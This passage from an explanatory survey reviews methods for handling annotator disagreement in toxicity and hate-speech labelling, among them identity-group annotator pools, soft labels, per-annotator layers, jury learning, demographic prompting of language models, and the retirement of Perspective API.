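Recruitment addresses the third premise. The simplest option is a balanced pool, with equal numbers from each group whatever their share of the population. This helps, but a panel drawn from a balanced pool still usually overrules the minority. In the earlier example of a text that 60% of a minority and 10% of everyone else find toxic, five annotators from a balanced pool would mark it as toxic 24% of the time, compared with 4% for a representative pool and 68% for five members of the minority.

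Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, tested single-group annotator pools. A recruitment company assembled three pools of Americans: African American people, LGBTQ people, and a control pool of people who were neither. Each pool gave five ratings to each of the same 25,500 comments from news websites. The researchers chose a third of the comments for mentioning African Americans and another third for mentioning LGBTQ people.

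The table shows each pool's odds of applying a label, relative to the control pool.

| Label | African American pool | LGBTQ pool |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 1.01 (not significant) | 1.04 |
| Identity attack | 1.06 | 1.10 |
| Insult | 0.94 | 1.08 |
| Profanity | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| Threat | 1.40 | 1.22 |

Most of these differences are small, and African American annotators were slightly less likely than the control pool to see insults. The tests also find significance too easily. The regression has only three degrees of freedom, so it cannot include a baseline for each annotator. A few strict annotators could therefore produce a significant difference between pools.

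Pools with similar totals can still disagree about particular comments. On about 12% of comments, the average rating of the African American or LGBTQ pool differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale. Chance must explain part of this, because two panels of five would differ by that much 11% of the time if every rater were equally likely to call a comment "toxic" or "not toxic". Goyal and colleagues did not compare their pools with random ones. They stress that 71% of the disputed comments mention an identity group, but the dataset was designed so that about 67% of all comments do.

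Some individual comments are more convincing. One commenter noted that a news story did not mention that the killer was black and the victims white. All five African American annotators found this toxic, and none of the control annotators did. All of the control annotators, but no African American annotators, objected to a sarcastic remark that a suspect was "not brown enough" to count as a terrorist. The control annotators may have missed the sarcasm.

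Goyal and colleagues then trained a classifier on each pool's labels. The table gives the probability that each classifier scores a random toxic text above a random harmless one, and includes Perspective API for comparison.

| Test set | Control labels | African American labels | LGBTQ labels | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial sentences | 0.973 | 0.972 | 0.987 | 0.994 |
| HateCheck | 0.746 | 0.709 | 0.792 | 0.664 |
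| News comments | 0.903 | 0.914 | 0.869 | 0.974 |

Of the three classifiers, the one trained on LGBTQ annotators' labels performed best on HateCheck and worst on news comments. Training on one group's labels can also make a classifier worse for another group. Compared with the classifier trained on the control labels, the one trained on African American annotators' labels was worse at telling harmless sentences containing "gay" or "queer" from toxic ones, while the one trained on LGBTQ annotators' labels was better.

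The annotators were all aged 18 to 35, so these pools provide no evidence about older African American or LGBTQ readers. The company also screened candidates with 50 practice questions and chose the highest scorers. The questions left out ambiguous comments about the two groups, but the screening could still have removed people with unusual views.

### Training on the share of votes

Recruitment has little effect if the researchers then merge all the labels by majority vote. The easiest way to keep the disagreement is to train on the share of annotators who chose a label, which addresses the first premise. In the usual loss formula, the gold label is 0 or 1. Replacing it with the share *q* gives

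−[*q* log *p* + (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*)],

where *p* is the model's probability. The loss is smallest when *p* = *q*, so the model does best by predicting how many people would choose the label. If 15% of people object to jokes about care homes, the ideal output for such jokes is 0.15. A platform can then decide whether to act at 0.10 or at 0.50.

With only three annotators, the recorded share for such a joke is zero 61% of the time. These errors partly cancel out if the training data contain many similar jokes. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) cites work by Fornaciari and colleagues, who had a model predict the distribution of annotators' labels as an additional task. This improved results even for part-of-speech tagging, where people disagree less.

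Like any share of votes, a score of 0.15 doesn't show who objects.

### One output per annotator

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues predicted each annotator's own label, which also addresses the second premise. Their version of BERT turns a text into 768 numbers, and this part of the network is the same for all annotators. Each annotator then has a separate final layer that converts the numbers into the probability that this person would choose the label. If three of 18 annotators labelled a text, training uses only the errors from those three annotators' layers. For a new text, the model takes the majority of the 18 layers' predictions.

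They tested this on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 people had labelled as hate speech or not. The scores in the table measure how well each method predicts the majority label.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on the majority label | 49.5% | 68.8% | 57.3% |
| Train a separate model for each annotator | 64.0% | 46.1% | 53.5% |
| Share the network, with a final layer for each annotator | 59.0% | 60.0% | 59.5% |

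Separate models did worst because some annotators had labelled too few posts to train a model on. Sharing the network solved much of this problem and took only 9% longer than ordinary training. But the gain over ordinary training was a modest 2.2 points. A nearly identical design that predicted all 18 labels from a single layer scored only 56.9%. The shared network also missed 40% of the hateful posts, compared with 31% for ordinary training, but it raised fewer false alarms.

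On GoEmotions, the method did better than ordinary training for two of six emotions. When the researchers kept only the 53 annotators with more than 1,000 labels each, it did better for four. The results of repeated runs largely overlapped, so these differences may be due to chance.

The method is more useful for finding disputed texts. If a share *v* of the layers votes "hateful", the disagreement is *v*(1 − *v*), which is 0 when the vote is unanimous and 0.25 when it is evenly split. On Gab, the average disagreement was 0.05 when the model's final answer was correct and 0.17 when it was wrong. A platform could send texts with divided votes to human moderators.

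A majority vote among the layers can still overrule a minority. If the layers correctly predict that three of the 18 annotators would object, those three predictions are outvoted, as the three annotators would have been. Keeping individual views separate until the end changes the outcome only if the voting rule also changes.

### Juries and targeted groups

Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, lets the user choose which annotators' predicted ratings count. A model learns to predict each annotator's rating from the text, the annotator's ID and their demographics. The user then specifies the composition of a jury, for example half women and half men. The system selects annotators who match that composition, predicts their ratings of a new text, and returns the spread of ratings and an overall verdict.

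A jury's composition can decide its verdict. Suppose 60% of annotators over 65 and 10% of younger ones consider a comment toxic. A jury of ten with two members over 65 would cast about two votes for "toxic", while a jury of ten entirely over 65 would cast about six.

Fleisig and colleagues report that Gordon's model had an average error of 0.81 on Kumar's toxicity data when given the annotators' demographics, and 0.61 when also given each annotator's identity. Much of its accuracy therefore comes from information about individual annotators. If the dataset contains only four women over 65, a jury of older women reflects those four people's habits more than the views of older women in general.

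Fleisig and colleagues also object that users may not recognise which group a text targets, or may choose a jury that confirms their own opinion. They automated the choice with two models. The first identifies the groups a text targets. The second predicts how each annotator would rate the text, using the annotator's demographics and answers to a survey about online habits. The system then uses the predicted ratings of annotators who belong to the targeted groups.

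| What the model predicts | Error, text only | Error, with annotator information | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual ratings | 0.88 | 0.69 | 22% |
| Variance between a text's annotators | 1.16 | 0.78 | 33% |
| Average rating by the targeted group | 0.76 | 0.59 | 22% |
| Variance within the targeted group | 1.69 | 1.22 | 28% |

These gains may partly come from recognising individuals too. The researchers split the data by comment, so most annotators in the test data probably also appeared in the training data, and nearly every combination of survey answers and demographics belonged to only one person. A fair test of predictions for a new group member would keep all of that person's labels out of training.

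The model also has trouble identifying the targeted group. In 100 comments that the researchers checked by hand, it named exactly the right groups in 58% and at least one right group in 81%. When it missed a group, the text most often targeted people because of race. Fleisig and colleagues recommend using the predictions to find texts that members of a community should review, and warn against using the predictions to replace recruiting those members.

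### Grouping annotators by agreement

Most datasets don't record annotators' demographics, and many annotators have labelled too few texts to train a separate layer for each. Belay and colleagues group annotators who tend to agree, identifying them only by anonymous ID numbers. They calculate kappa for every pair of annotators on the texts both labelled, and treat 1 − kappa as the distance between them. A standard clustering algorithm then divides the annotators into a few groups, usually three. They merge the labels within each group and train a model with one output per group.

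They tested several versions of this approach on 40 datasets in 18 languages. The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each category, measured against the majority labels.

| Task | Trained on majority labels | Single layer for all groups | Separate layer for each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 42.7% | 55.1% | 54.1% |
| Emotion | 45.1% | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Hate speech | 61.2% | 73.6% | 73.9% |

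The gains look large partly because some of the majority-label models seem to have learned nothing. In the Mozambican Portuguese sentiment data, 66% of the tweets are neutral, so a program that always answers "neutral" would have a macro-F1 score of 26.5%, exactly what the majority-label model scored. The majority-label scores for Nigerian Pidgin, Kinyarwanda and Yorùbá are also close to what a program would get by always choosing the most common label.

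Without these four languages, the average sentiment score is 52.6% for training on majority labels and about 48% for either alternative, so the sentiment results give no evidence that modelling groups works better. Belay and colleagues also formed clusters in only 15 of the 40 datasets. Many of the others had just three annotators, so each annotator counted as a group.

### Learning which annotators resemble each other

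In *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) group annotators by both their traits and their labels. Their network converts an annotator's age, gender, education and other traits into a list of numbers. Training makes two annotators' lists more similar when the annotators give a text the same label, and less similar when they disagree. The network combines the list with the text to predict the annotator's label.

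On the Measuring Hate Speech data, this method predicted individual labels with an F1 score of 0.725, compared with 0.608 for a shared network with a layer for each annotator and 0.415 for a model given only the text. However, the advantage over the text-only model nearly disappeared when Zhang and Çöltekin changed the language model that processes the texts.

| Language model that reads the text | Hate speech, text only | Hate speech, with traits | Toxicity, text only | Toxicity, with traits |
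|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT | 0.415 | 0.725 | 0.486 | 0.645 |
| BERT | 0.698 | 0.708 | 0.593 | 0.629 |
| RoBERTa | 0.702 | 0.710 | 0.613 | 0.645 |

The method therefore adds about 0.01 for hate speech and 0.03 for toxicity when the text-only model works properly. Even this gain may not reflect group differences. The training set includes 2,315 of the 2,316 annotators in the hate-speech data, so a rare combination of traits can identify a person whose labels the network has already seen. Zhang and Çöltekin present their result as a challenge to Orlikowski and colleagues, who found no benefit from demographics in Kumar's data. They did not, however, repeat the comparison with random groups.

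They also report that annotators with the same education or age end up close together in the network, and take this as evidence that those traits matter. But the network calculates each annotator's position from those traits, so people who share a trait would tend to be close together even if the trait had no effect on their labels.

The F1 score for hate-speech predictions rose from 0.662 for annotators up to 25 to 0.778 for those over 65, and was 0.735 for women and 0.711 for men. The higher score for older annotators could reflect how often they used the label "hateful" rather than more accurate predictions, since F1 tends to be higher for a group that uses that label more often.

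### Asking a language model to answer as someone else

A language model can label texts without new annotators. In demographic prompting, the researcher gives the model a text and asks how a person of a certain age, gender or background would rate it. If this worked, it would help with the third premise, because researchers could add the views of people missing from the annotator pool.

In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) tested five open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters on toxicity, sentiment, politeness, offensiveness and emotion. They tried every combination of the recorded traits and measured agreement with people's answers, using a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. The table shows some of the larger changes.

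| Task | Model | Traits in the prompt | Kappa without traits | Kappa with traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Mistral | LGBTQ status, politics | 0.276 | 0.323 |
| Offensiveness | Qwen | Race | 0.205 | 0.256 |
| Offensiveness | Gemma | Age | 0.248 | 0.152 |
| Politeness | Llama | Race | 0.349 | 0.252 |
| Politeness | DeepSeek | Race | 0.244 | 0.101 |

Four of the five models improved on toxicity with the best combination of demographic traits, but four did best on politeness with no traits. In the emotion task, giving the person's age raised Mistral's accuracy by 12.9 percentage points and Qwen's by 3.8, while every demographic prompt made Gemma and DeepSeek worse. The emotion data come from a survey in which people described their own experiences, so the traits in that task are the writer's, not an annotator's.

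Kamruzzaman and colleagues emphasise that agreement was usually highest with one to three traits and never with all eight. Luck explains part of this, because there are 56 possible combinations of three traits but only one of all eight, so the best three-trait prompt had 56 chances to score well. But luck can't explain why the full set often did worse than no traits at all. Long profiles therefore also seem to lower agreement.

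The study's explanation for the failures is less convincing. For sentiment, words that predicted a positive rating from women often predicted a negative one from men (the two groups' word weights had a correlation of −0.63). Kamruzzaman and colleagues argue that no single prompt can satisfy such opposed groups, but each prompt names only one gender. If men and women read the same words in opposite ways, specifying a person's gender should be especially useful, provided the model has learned how the groups differ.

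Mohammadi and colleagues ran a similar test on 692 of the EXIST tweets about sexism. They gave four models invented profiles that specified gender, age, ethnicity, education and region, collected six answers per tweet and used the majority answer.

| Model | English, no profile | English, with profile | Spanish, no profile | Spanish, with profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 50% | 47% | 43% | 43% |
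| Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) | 66% | 64% | 64% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 75% | 75% | 77% |
| GPT-4o mini | 79% | 78% | 81% | 80% |

Profiles lowered accuracy in six of the eight comparisons and raised it in one. Most of the changes are too small to distinguish from chance with about 350 tweets per language. The test also measured agreement with a single answer per tweet, which is a poor way to judge whether a model can imitate a particular 50-year-old woman. A perfect imitation would be marked wrong whenever she disagreed with the majority.

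The models in these two studies are all small or outdated, so stronger ones may do better. The weak results for individuals fit those of Wang and colleagues, who found that profiles helped models mainly when they predicted averages.

Leaving out the profile does not make a model neutral. Kamruzzaman and colleagues cite studies in which the default answers of language models were closest to those of white and younger annotators.

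Simulating a group can also turn a tendency into a stereotype. If 60% of people over 70 find "old lady" offensive, a model that has learned this may answer "offensive" every time it plays someone over 70. It would be right about 60% of the individuals, but the simulated group would include none of the 40% who don't mind the phrase. Mohammadi and colleagues share the concern that simulated people differ too little within groups, though they did not test it. A direct test would compare the spread of a model's answers with the spread among real members of the group.

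### The end of Perspective API

General language models are also taking over from dedicated toxicity classifiers. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective API's last day, citing advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool. Jigsaw offers no direct help with moving to another service.

A general model can process a whole conversation. Perspective, as Hartmann and colleagues point out, scored each text in isolation, without information about who was speaking to whom, and used only the first 501 characters. It therefore could not tell a friendly greeting with a reclaimed slur from an attack. Moderation models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma also accept a written policy, which works much like prescriptive guidelines for human annotators, so a platform can change its definition of abuse without collecting new labels.

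Without Perspective, researchers lose a common reference point. It was free, covered 18 languages and came with published information about its design and biases, so researchers could run the same checks on it for years. According to *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020), Perspective scored "I am a woman" at 0.42 and "I am a man" at 0.20 in August 2017, and had improved greatly three years later in response to criticism.

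However, Jigsaw did not publish who Perspective's annotators were. Hartmann and colleagues say that outsiders can therefore measure its high toxicity scores for African American English but cannot tell whether the annotators, their instructions or the choice of texts caused them. The public definition of toxicity also requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but the instructions let annotators label a comment toxic if it met either condition.

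Jigsaw also retrained the model without giving users version numbers. When researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of texts for testing language models, about 10,000 texts changed from toxic to not toxic and 232 changed the other way, so the number of toxic texts fell by 49%. In a study that compared comments scored in different years, a software update could therefore have looked like a change in people's behaviour.

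Many replacements for Perspective share these problems. Hartmann and colleagues note that the open classifier Detoxify learned from Jigsaw's own datasets, and that OpenAI's moderation service can switch models without changing the name. When a model follows a policy prompt, whoever writes the prompt defines toxicity, and few people keep track of prompt versions. General models may also have inherited some of Perspective's errors. Filtering training data with Perspective removed a disproportionate amount of African American English and LGBTQ writing, and probably made models trained on the filtered data worse at understanding both.

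Replacing Perspective with a general model does not fill the demographic gap among annotators. If the provider does not disclose whose judgements shaped the model, users know no more about those people than they did about Perspective's annotators. Hartmann and colleagues recommend open models with fixed versions, published prompts and settings, and human labels for evaluation where possible. They have also released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so that researchers can compare new classifiers with Perspective after it closes.

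### Whose view should govern

None of these methods can determine whose judgement should count. Fleisig and colleagues favour members of the targeted group, because they suffer the harm and usually know most about it. This argument is strong when a text insults a single group, but harder to apply when a text affects several groups.

One comment in Goyal and colleagues' data sarcastically quotes Jesus as telling people to love their neighbour unless he is gay. Four of the five control annotators found it toxic, but none of the LGBTQ annotators did. The comment defends gay people by mocking Christians who reject them, so one could argue that Christians are the targeted group. Goyal and colleagues had no pool of Christian annotators, and they leave open what to do when pools disagree.

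Members of a group also disagree with each other. If 55% of older readers object to a joke, reporting "the view of older people" as an objection ignores the other 45%, because it is still a majority vote within a smaller group.

A platform could avoid choosing which group's judgments to follow by flagging a text whenever any group objects, but this would increase false alarms. If a model wrongly predicts an objection to 5% of harmless texts for each group, and these errors are independent, a platform with ten groups would flag 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of harmless texts. The rule would also flag ordinary posts about a same-sex wedding if a group that dislikes gay people objected to them.

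Jury learning at least makes visible the choice of whose judgments count, since somebody has to specify the jury, whereas a majority vote leaves that choice implicit in whom the researchers happened to recruit. Hartmann and colleagues want the people affected to help define toxicity and developers to document lasting disagreements between groups. They do not think everyone has to agree. A platform could also use different rules for different decisions, for example requiring broad agreement before it deletes a comment but warning readers when only the targeted group is likely to object.

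### What writers leave out

Better labels cannot remove an error gap that comes from how people write, such as men expressing their feelings less explicitly than women. Suppose 40 men and 40 women are sad, and 32 of the men and 36 of the women show some sign of it in their posts. A classifier that recognises every sign will still miss 8 of the sad men and 4 of the sad women.

The methods in this section would not find the other eight men. If a sad man writes only "I'm fine", annotators of every age and gender will probably choose neutral. If they do, the share of votes for sadness is zero, every jury agrees, and the model predicts no disagreement, so the post is not sent to a human moderator. A language model answering as a man of the same age has only the same text to judge from. To find all eight, the classifier would have to flag the posts of all 68 men who show no sign of sadness, 60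 of whom are not sad.

Earlier posts or a mood tag from the writer could help, because they add information that the text lacks. A helpline could not use corrected totals for men and women to decide whom to contact, because the totals do not show which men are sad.
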